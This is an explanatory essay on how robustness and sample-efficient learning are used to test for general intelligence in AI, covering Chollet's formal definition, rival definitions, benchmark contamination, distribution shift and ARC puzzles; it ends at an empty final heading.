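# Robustness and Sample-Efficient Learning as Tests of General Intelligence in AI

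## What robustness and fast learning are meant to show

Researchers use robustness and sample-efficient learning to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has general intelligence or only a collection of separate skills. General intelligence in AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a disputed term. A working definition is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, about as efficiently as a human does. To test robustness, researchers change the conditions of a familiar task and check whether the system still performs well. To test sample-efficient learning, they give the system a task it has not seen before and measure how much experience it needs to learn it.

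Researchers test for robustness and fast learning because a system can score highly on ordinary tests in several ways, some of which involve very little that anyone would call intelligence. This is possible because of how developers build these systems and usually test them.

### Training and using a model

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times.

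The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. In pre-training, developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly on smaller sets of chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human preferences sometimes determine which outputs count as good, though in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Finally, developers build software around the model, such as a chat window, web search or a memory for notes.

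After training, a person can type a request, and the model computes a response from the request and its weights. Many recent models first write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", which improves their results on hard problems. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, so anything a model learns from a conversation is held in the text it is processing. That information is lost when the text is removed, unless the surrounding software has stored it.

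A model learns during training, from more text than any person could read in many lifetimes, and it can also adjust to what a user shows it during a single task. People who say a model "learns quickly" usually mean within a single task, and they don't count what training required.

### Benchmarks and held-out items

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) describes a benchmark as a set of inputs with known right outcomes and a way of scoring the responses. He credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress. Everyone faces the same items, and anyone can repeat the test at little cost.

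Test items are useful as a sample of a larger set. If a program correctly labels a thousand photographs of cats and dogs, it will probably label other photographs of them correctly too. That inference no longer holds if the program saw the same thousand photographs in training, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers gather training text from across the internet, and that text can include published test questions.

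The usual remedy is to hold out test items, keeping them away from developers and from anything a model might read. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of model performance, gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". In the same update, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it, scoring so close to the top that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

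Keeping test questions hidden guards against memorised answers, but much less against practice. If developers know what kind of question is coming, they can train a model on a million questions of that kind, and the hidden ones will then be much like those it has already seen. Chollet made this complaint about test suites that cover many tasks. The tasks were still known in advance, so a high score could reflect preparation for each of them, however many the suite included.

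### Skill, and the ability to gain it

Skill is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. It differs from the ability to gain skills, but the two are hard to separate in people. No one is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so anyone who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. Playing chess well is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in a person, but the same reasoning fails for a machine that came to play well some other way.

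In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov. On Chollet's account, researchers then found that they had learned how to build a chess program, but that neither the program nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Early researchers had reason to hope for more. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess seemed to involve, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and it was natural to expect a program to need all of these to win.

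A small change to the rules can leave a strong chess program unable to play. Stockfish is the strongest chess program in the world. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, note that Stockfish cannot play Horde because it aims for checkmate and White has no king. They had to use a different program with the variant built in. A casual human player can learn the new goal from one sentence and start playing, though perhaps badly.

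Programs that learn chess from examples cope better than this, though unevenly. *Chess960* is ordinary chess with the back-row pieces starting in a shuffled order. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a small neural network's fast-chess rating fell from 2054 to 1539 when the starting positions were shuffled. Human players lose their memorised openings in Chess960 too, so part of such a drop is not specific to machines. Mészáros and colleagues trained a larger network on more than 500 million positions and then tested it on boards unlike any of them. On familiar positions it always chose a legal move. On the strangest boards, with up to 15 white knights, it still followed the rules 90% of the time but rarely played well, choosing one of Stockfish's ten best moves in only 14% of cases.

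*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes the best-known argument about Go. It was published the year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. People play Go on boards of many sizes, boards with holes and boards wrapped into a doughnut, and under a rule by which the first capture wins. A skilled player adjusts to these variants without relearning the game. The paper argued that programmers would have had to rewrite and retrain AlphaGo for many of them. This was an inference from the program's design, and nobody had tested it. According to the paper, AlphaGo had learned from 100 million games or more by the time of the match, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

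*The Othello AI Arena* (2025), which proposes a test of adaptation to altered Othello boards, describes how one experienced board-game player adjusted to a new board. The player quickly saw that results did not match expectations, spent the first game trying out moves to find what had changed, and used familiar rules of thumb such as taking the corners early. This is only an anecdote about one player, but it illustrates well the ability that AlphaGo lacked, according to the Go argument.

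Chollet explains the gap by saying that developers can "buy" skill, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. He illustrates the second method with a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and in any new situation it plays the move stored for the closest match. Given enough entries, it could master any video game that can generate unlimited practice, but this would not make it any better at learning the next game. Because a score in the first game cannot distinguish this program from a quick learner, Chollet proposed measuring learning itself and formally defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize foundation runs tests based on his idea, and its page *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency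 of humans.

Not everyone needs to test for adaptation. Chollet grants that if the aim is a machine that plays chess, chess skill is the right thing to measure. A popular definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. On that definition, skill that comes from extensive training data or built-in knowledge counts in full, provided it covers enough of that work. The case for testing adaptation is strongest where nobody can list the situations in advance, as with a household robot or a car on an open road.

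### Two properties that come apart

Robustness and fast learning both concern unfamiliar situations, and people often discuss them together. To see how they differ, suppose a taxi driver and a student move from France, where traffic keeps right, to Britain, where it keeps left, and each buys a car with the steering wheel on the right.

The taxi driver habitually keeps her own seat next to the middle of the road, so in a British car she drives on the correct side from the first minute. She is robust to the change without having learned anything. The student's habit is to keep right, so he pulls out towards oncoming traffic, hears the horns, and after an hour is driving competently. He learns fast, but his new habit is fragile, and on a wet night he turns out of an empty car park onto the wrong side.

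An observer who rode with the drivers only on a dry afternoon at the end of the week might rate them equally. To tell them apart, the observer has to watch the first minute for robustness and the next hour for improvement, which is adaptation. A newcomer who needs less driving to reach a given standard has higher sample efficiency. Because the student later makes a mistake, the observer has to test robustness again, this time on the skill he has just learned.

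If the taxi driver had brought her French car, which has the steering wheel on the left, the same habit would have put her on the wrong side of the road. Robustness is always to a particular change, and a good result under one change may not carry over to another.

Machines show the same separation. A program that sorts lists by a proven method can sort any list correctly without learning anything. KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level, learned an enormous amount in training but still turned out to be fragile. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. The opponents won by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered badly, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Only the opponents' style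 of play was unusual, since the rules, board and goal had stayed the same.

Researchers use "robustness" in different senses. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies it to systems that do well in varied situations they never saw in training. Chollet uses it only for handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats, and uses "flexibility" for coping with situations a system's makers did not foresee. The broader use of "robustness" is now common and is the one that fits the Go and driving cases.

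### Why fixed tests stopped being enough

Researchers turned to these tests because programs kept earning high scores without showing the broad ability researchers had expected. Chess and Go were early cases. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and Chollet recounts that players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

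The systems with the best scores no longer do only one thing. One language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions on law and chemistry. The complaint now is that their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scores above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations and a gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also calls the same generation of systems "jagged", because they failed at some basic tasks and struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Test results often overstated how useful the systems were in practice. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, but the unevenness has not obviously gone. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great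 trouble working out what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's judgement rather than a measurement.

Breadth of this kind is hard to interpret. A model may do many things because it can learn almost anything, or because its training data covered many things. These explanations predict different scores only on unfamiliar tasks, so arguments about AGI have come to rely heavily on tests of changed conditions and new tasks. Those arguments now concern released models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%, with the foundation's standard software, on a test made of unfamiliar games.

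### The questions that follow

How much such a score shows depends on what it means to define intelligence as efficiency, and whether anyone can calculate it. It also depends on when a task is really new to a model whose training data included much of the internet, how well performance holds up when conditions change, and how much experience machines need compared with people.

Other questions concern the results. How well have systems worked out a rule from a few examples, as in the first two ARC-AGI tests, and learned an unfamiliar game by playing it, as in the third? How much of their performance comes from the model, and how much from the memory and tools around it? Does a system retain what it learns on one task for the next? Do the scores predict how well it will do at real work? If a system passed all of these tests, would that show general intelligence or only support a narrower conclusion?

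## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a chosen range of tasks. His definition accounts for how much the learner knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks went beyond its training. Intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He wanted a definition that researchers could use to compare AI systems with each other and with people, and did not claim it was the only correct one.

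### The parts of the definition

In Chollet's framework, a task presents situations and scores the responses to them. In chess, each board position is a situation and each move is a response. The learner produces what he calls a skill program, a fixed procedure that responds to situations in the learner's place, and a test measures how well that procedure does.

When developers train a neural network to play one game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Any intelligence is in the procedure, even though the network has the skill. A language model can play either role. It is a skill program produced by its developers' training run, but when it works out a new task from a few examples in its input, it is the intelligent system, and its way of handling that task is the skill program.

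The scope is the range of tasks used to compare systems. Whoever makes the comparison gives each task a value and sets the minimum skill that counts as solving it.

A curriculum is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that a learner goes through in training. A learner may do better with a good teacher than with a bad one, so the definition includes every curriculum that brings the learner up to the threshold and weights each by its probability.

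Priors are the relevant information the learner has before training on the task begins. Someone who plays draughts already knows about boards, turns and captures, which helps her learn chess. Her knowledge of French cooking doesn't help, so it hardly counts as a prior. When a language model is given a new puzzle, anything relevant it learned in pre-training is a prior.

Experience is the relevant information a learner receives during training that it had not already absorbed. Suppose a course has a hundred steps, and a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten while a slow learner needs all hundred. The last ninety steps add nothing to the fast learner's experience, because they contain nothing new for it, but all hundred add to the slow learner's.

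Generalization difficulty is how much of a task's solution is not already given by the best solution to its training cases. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. The shortest rule leaves out information that was not needed for the training cases but was needed for the new point.

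### Measuring information by the length of programs

Chollet quantifies these ideas with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity (or Kolmogorov complexity) of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

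The relative complexity of one object given another is the length of the shortest program that produces the first from the second. If a few edits turn one program into another, their relative complexity is low. Because skill programs are also data, relative complexity can measure how far apart two solutions are, or how much of a solution a system already contains.

Write H(solution) for the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required level, and read the vertical bar as "given". The three quantities are then fractions of that length:

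Priors: P = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] ÷ H(solution)

Experience: E = the sum, over all training steps, of [H(solution | system so far) − H(solution | system so far, new data)] ÷ H(solution)

Generalization difficulty: GD = H(solution | best training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. If describing it takes only 900 more bits given the initial system, the priors are 0.1. If the data from one training step reduce the remainder by 20 bits, that step adds 0.02 to the experience. The "best training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Chollet describes difficulty in words as the share of the solution that this program accounts for, but his formula gives the share it doesn't account for, and his examples fit the formula.

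### The formula and a worked example

The full definition, for tasks with a set threshold of skill, is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω · θ · Σ [ p(C) · GD ÷ (P + E) ]

For each curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, the formula divides the generalization difficulty by the total of priors and experience, and multiplies the result by p(C), the probability of that curriculum. It then adds up these results, multiplies the sum by θ, the threshold skill, and by ω, the value of solving the task, and averages over all tasks. Curricula that leave the system short of the threshold add nothing, so a system that learns a task in only half its attempts gets about half the score for it.

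Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1.0. The second starts with priors of 0.6 and needs the same experience, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.5. They would tie on a leaderboard, but by this definition the first is twice as intelligent as the second on this task.

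These round numbers slightly overstate the second system's result. Difficulty in the formula is the part of the solution that the initial system leaves unexplained, so for a system that starts with 60% of the solution, it is at most about 0.4, and so is the ratio. At the extreme, if developers write the whole solution into a program, the difficulty is near zero, and so is the program's score, however well it performs.

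### What is new, and to whom

The formula includes the initial system because developers can build their own knowledge into it. For this reason, Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they also be new to its developers. For example, an engineer might study a thousand photographs and write fixed rules for sorting them. Those photographs are new to the program, but they do not test its developer-aware generalization because the engineer has already seen them. Such a test would require photographs that are new to both.

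He also grades generalization by how far new situations depart from what the system and its developers prepared for. The lowest grade is no generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalize in his sense, however reliable it is, because it faces no uncertainty. The same is true of the proven sorting method in the previous section. Local generalization, his narrow "robustness", depends on training with many similar cases. Broad generalization, his "flexibility", covers a whole category of related tasks, as when a robot makes a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

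In 2019, Chollet's only examples of the extreme level of generalization were humans and possibly some other animals. He doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had reached the broad level, but this was before today's language models. He uses "general" intelligence to mean extreme generalization across the range of things people do, and he rejects the goal of building an intelligence that could handle every possible task in the universe.

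### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter set out to define the kind of absolute measure that Chollet rejects. They used much the same mathematics as he does, but measured success rather than the efficiency of learning. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

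An agent is anything that takes actions, and its environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game or problem fits this scheme. Their measure is:

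Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.

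The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment that carries very little weight, and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the maximum score. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

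Legg and Hutter's measure does not penalize an agent for its priors. It puts no limits on the agent's internal workings, and an agent that starts with useful knowledge scores higher because it collects rewards sooner. Mastering one game adds little to the sum, so narrow knowledge doesn't earn a high score, but extensive knowledge can. The weights shrink so fast that a finite number of simple environments account for nearly all of the total, so an astronomically large table listing in advance what to do after each possible history in those environments could score almost as high as AIXI. The same table would score close to zero on Chollet's formula because it contains its solutions from the start.

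Someone who only wants to know what an agent will achieve need not care about the table. The difference matters when a test covers a small sample of environments, as every real test does, because developers can prepare for that sample. A measure that ignores priors cannot detect this preparation.

### Whether anyone can calculate the score

These definitions get their precision from mathematical quantities that cannot be computed. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but finds Chollet's formal version unconvincing. One reason is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless.

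Adding the same constant to both lengths in a ratio can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich supposes that in one language the numerator of the difficulty fraction is 1 and the denominator is 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. In another language, both lengths might be greater by a million, which makes the difficulty 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task then goes from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest because the language changed.

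Agreeing on one language would remove that problem, but Gurevich shows that no computable function can stay within a fixed distance of the true complexity. Finding a program of a certain length proves that the complexity is no greater than that length, though in general nobody can tell how much shorter the shortest program might be.

Universal intelligence has the same weakness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with a suitable choice of the reference machine that runs the programs, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on any single environment one likes. Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition from a test. They note that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and although nobody can check for every pattern, statisticians still test for randomness by looking for many particular ones. For a practical test, they suggest measures of complexity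 that also count a program's running time, which a computer can calculate. The C-Test, an earlier test by other researchers, already graded letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m, by this kind of calculated complexity, and people have taken it with sensible results.

Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that all of them can learn, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill. His ARC puzzles follow this plan. Gurevich grants that algorithmic information theory can inspire such a project.

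Researchers can use the formula to design experiments, but not to give a model an intelligence score such as 0.7. These experiments work well for comparing two small programs that start from nothing. They work less well for large language models, because the comparison requires the systems to have similar priors and nobody can list what such a model absorbed in pre-training.

### A human choice of tasks

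Chollet wants general AI to be tested on tasks that people do, with the AI starting from knowledge like a human infant's. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this ties the definition of intelligence to one species.

Chollet argues that intelligence is always for some range of problems. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can beat the others only on problems that suit it. People, too, are good only at some problems. They are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They handle two-dimensional puzzles easily, three-dimensional ones with more trouble, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet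 compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with running, swimming and climbing but would be no use on the surface of Venus.

Legg and Hutter do not limit their measure to a human scope, and they accept that people might not score very high on it compared with some learning algorithms. But they still have to choose which environments matter more. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight, and which environments count as simple depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet makes the same sort of choice explicitly, so others can dispute it.

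*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer: the skill-acquisition approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. In principle the formula avoids this problem, since anyone can add other tasks to its scope. But researchers can't compute the formula, so in practice they rely on existing tests, and the measure is only as broad as those tests. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a similar doubt with Gurevich, asking what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

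### Computation, energy and adaptation

The formula measures only information. A program that tries billions of candidate rules until one explains three examples has used very little experience, so it counts as efficient no matter how much electricity it used. Chollet acknowledges that the formula leaves out the computation needed to learn and use a skill, the time and energy spent, and the risks taken while learning. He thought information was the most useful thing to measure at the time, and noted that a learner who needs less experience often saves energy and avoids danger as well. Anyone who cares about the other factors can add them to the formula.

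Other researchers include limited resources in the definition itself. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he designed a reasoning system on the assumption that knowledge and resources always run short. Bennett defines intelligence as adaptability, which includes how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some others. In his view, an AGI would adapt at least as generally as a human scientist.

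Bennett also departs from Chollet's approach because he thinks it makes no sense to credit software alone with intelligence when the same software behaves differently on different hardware and in different surroundings. He calls that mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and finds it in Legg and Hutter too. His own definition treats software, hardware and environment as one system. Its drawback is that neither of two systems counts as more adaptable if each can do a task that the other can't, which will be true of most pairs of real systems. Chollet's average would still rank them on the tasks they share.

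Bennett also says that Chollet equates simplicity with generality, but this is hard to reconcile with the example of the points on the line, where the simplest rule fails. Their views on this are closer than Bennett suggests. Bennett recommends choosing the least restrictive rule that still solves the task, instead of the shortest one. He reports that this raised the rate of successful generalization by 110% to 500% in experiments on binary arithmetic.

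*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence in still more physical terms, by how much energy a system uses to acquire useful internal structure. Energy is easy to measure with a meter, but according to the paper, nobody yet has a good way to measure "useful structure", so the ratio of the two can't yet be calculated reliably.

### Learning quickly and ending up competent

It would seem odd to call a system highly intelligent if it learned the basics of everything in minutes but never got any further. Chen extends this point with an example of two students. One learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down. The other starts slowly but learns the last 10% faster. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, it is unclear which of them is more intelligent.

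Chollet's formula addresses the first worry. It counts only training that reaches the threshold, and it multiplies efficiency by the skill attained, so a system that never gets past the basics scores zero at a higher threshold. He also says that efficiency cannot be compared between systems that end up at very different levels of skill. The case of the two students is harder to resolve. The first comes out ahead at a threshold of 80%, but the second may come out ahead at 99%. The definition does not specify which threshold matters, and a single score for each student would hide this difference, so a fair comparison would report scores at several thresholds.

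Chen also cites evidence that children learn better than adults, and infers that defining intelligence as learning efficiency would mean people become less intelligent as they grow up. That conclusion might well follow, because adults also have more priors, which lower their score, though Chollet could reply that learning faster at some tasks does not prove learning faster on average across all of them. Whether the conclusion is absurd depends on what "intelligence" is meant to cover. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is what they have already learned. The everyday word covers both, and Chollet sets out to measure fluid intelligence. Chen's other criticism, that Chollet assumes unlimited data, is mistaken because experience is one of the two quantities Chollet divides by.

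### Newer attempts at a universal definition

Chen judges six existing definitions by four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for making vague concepts precise: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. He proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition applies to both people and machines, and it counts accumulated knowledge toward intelligence because knowledge improves prediction. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a quick learner from a well-prepared one, which Chollet's definition was meant to do.

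In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) rates systems by counting the settings people have to adjust by hand for them to do well on varied tasks, and considers a system with fewer such settings more adaptive.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) returns to Kolmogorov complexity. Its measure is meant to formalize how people informally judge intelligence. They first dismiss things with very little capacity, such as rocks and rivers. Then they consider how many different situations the thing responds to correctly, giving no credit for a response that only rephrases an earlier one. None of these steps involves how much training the responses took. The paper considers the objection that this merely redefines intelligence, and replies that there is no agreed definition to depart from. That is true, but the same reply could defend any definition,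 including one that gave a high score to the enormous table of prepared responses.

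## When a test task is really new to a system

A table of prepared responses fails only on tasks it wasn't prepared for, so a test of learning needs tasks that are new to the system being tested. Whether a task is new depends on the system's history. A crossword is new to the newspaper's readers but not to the person who wrote it. An AI system's history includes its training data, anything its developers programmed in, the test instructions, and earlier items in the same test. The less of the solution this history supplies, the newer the task. In Chollet's formula, a new task is one for which the system has low priors.

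*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a tiny neural network that starts from random weights and trains only on the one puzzle it has to solve, so every puzzle is new to it. Its designers knew this type of puzzle well, however, so it does not meet the stricter demand of developer-aware generalization. Large language models, by contrast, have been trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would be new to them.

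### Changed inputs, frequencies and rules

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what has changed. For example, developers might train a program on a year of ordinary post to read parcel labels at a British sorting office and decide which parcels need a customs form.

If senders switch from printed labels to handwritten ones, the inputs change but the right answer for each parcel stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it may cause the program to misread labels.

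Before Christmas, a larger share of parcels goes abroad, though the labels look the same and the rules haven't changed. Statisticians call this label shift. The program has learned that most parcels stay in the country, so when it is unsure about a smudged label, it guesses that no form is needed, and that guess is now wrong more often.

In January 2021, after Britain left the EU, parcels from Great Britain to France began to need a customs form. This is an example of concept shift, because the rule changed and the same parcel label now has a different right answer.

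Probability notation makes the distinction exact, with x as the input and y as the right answer. Changed inputs alter p(x), the mix of inputs, but not p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. Changed frequencies alter p(y), the mix of answers, but not p(x | y), which describes how parcels with a given answer look. A changed rule alters p(y | x).

Improving the program's reading would help it handle handwritten labels, but not adapt to a change in the law. To adapt, it needs new examples, feedback, or an explanation of the change. Tests of adaptation therefore rely mainly on changed rules. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker has to work out from a few examples.

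### Novelty in open-world research

Research on "open-world" AI studies systems whose environments change after the systems are built. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, divided the problem into detecting a novelty, characterizing it and adapting to it. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) address characterization in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*. They define a novelty as a change to a game's rules or scoring while the players' strategies stay fixed. They tested 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 such changes, and 10 poker strategies under five.

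In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting against a cooperator gives a player the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Doubling every payoff changes the numbers but not the sensible choices. If mutual cooperation is changed to give the highest payoff, defecting to exploit a cooperator lowers the player's own payoff. In poker, one of the changes was to let a straight beat a flush.

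To measure how disruptive a novelty is, Kejriwal and colleagues have every pair of strategies play a tournament before and after the change, and average the differences in their scores:

Impact(N) = [1 ÷ n(n − 1)] · Σ |A⁺(i, m) − A⁻(i, m)|

Here n is the number of strategies, A⁻(i, m) is strategy i's score against strategy m under the ordinary rules, and A⁺(i, m) is its score under novelty N. The score can be the share of games won. If a strategy wins 70% of its games against a rival under the ordinary rules and 40% under N, the difference for that pairing is 0.3.

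Because the two scores in any pairing must add up to 1, Impact shows how much a change alters the players' relative standing, but little about how much competence they lose. If a new rule confused both players equally, both might play far worse while their scores stayed the same.

The measure also uses one version of the game as the baseline for everyone, but how new a change is to a particular system depends on what that system has encountered before. In short-deck poker, for example, a flush beats a full house, so someone who plays it has already had to relearn the order of the hands. Another reordering would be less new to her than to a player who knows only the standard game.

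### How a task can fail to be new

In the simplest case of contamination, the exact test item was in the training data. A paraphrase can distort the result almost as much. If the training data has a question about trains leaving York, and the test asks about ships leaving Hull with the same speeds and distances, a search for matching text won't find the overlap, even though the answer is the same.

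A system can also train on other tasks from the program that generated the test. Until June 2026, Artificial Analysis's index included τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of customer service. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test's 114 tasks came from a pool of 2,285 program-generated tasks. The dataset is public, so a developer could have trained a model on the other 2,171 without using any from the test. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a high score could not have ruled it out.

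Finally, a developer can make so many imitations of the test that every real item lies close to one of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. This can produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize argues that covering the space of possible puzzles so densely greatly reduces, and may remove, the need to adapt during the test.

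Addition shows why density matters. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a program has stored the sums of a random tenth of these pairs. For more than 99% of new pairs, it will have stored the sum of a pair in which each number is within three of the one it needs. It can then get the right answer by counting up or down from the stored sum by at most six, so it needs little ability to add even though the question is new to it.

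Training on synthetic puzzles is common, and some teams disclose it. NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and published its method. Its small model, which also used test-time training, still scored only 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training on similar puzzles therefore does not guarantee a high score, at least for a small model on a small budget.

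### Evidence from Gemini 3 Deep Think

ARC Prize believes that the leading models have had this kind of dense practice on its first two tests, citing the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits from 0 to 9, which people see as colours. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, but the model's reasoning matched digits to colours: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

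Those are ARC's colours for 3 and 6. In another common numbering, used by computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. A coincidence is possible but unlikely, because a model that assigned ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would get both right one time in 90.

The model's training data almost certainly included ARC material, and the model recognised the format from the digits alone. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one ARC Prize draws. The foundation has published hundreds of puzzles, and people have discussed them online for years, so a model could learn the colour code from web text. Training on many similar puzzles would also teach it the code, and the remark fits both explanations. The remark is also not evidence that private puzzles leaked. Chollet and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate. They think it helped models solve the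 puzzles, but they cannot say by how much.

Researchers could renumber the colours, or replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, and run the same puzzles again. The logic would be unchanged, so a large fall in the score would suggest that the model had relied on the familiar format. A steady score would be weaker evidence that it had not, because developers often renumber the colours to make extra training puzzles.

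### Keeping test items new

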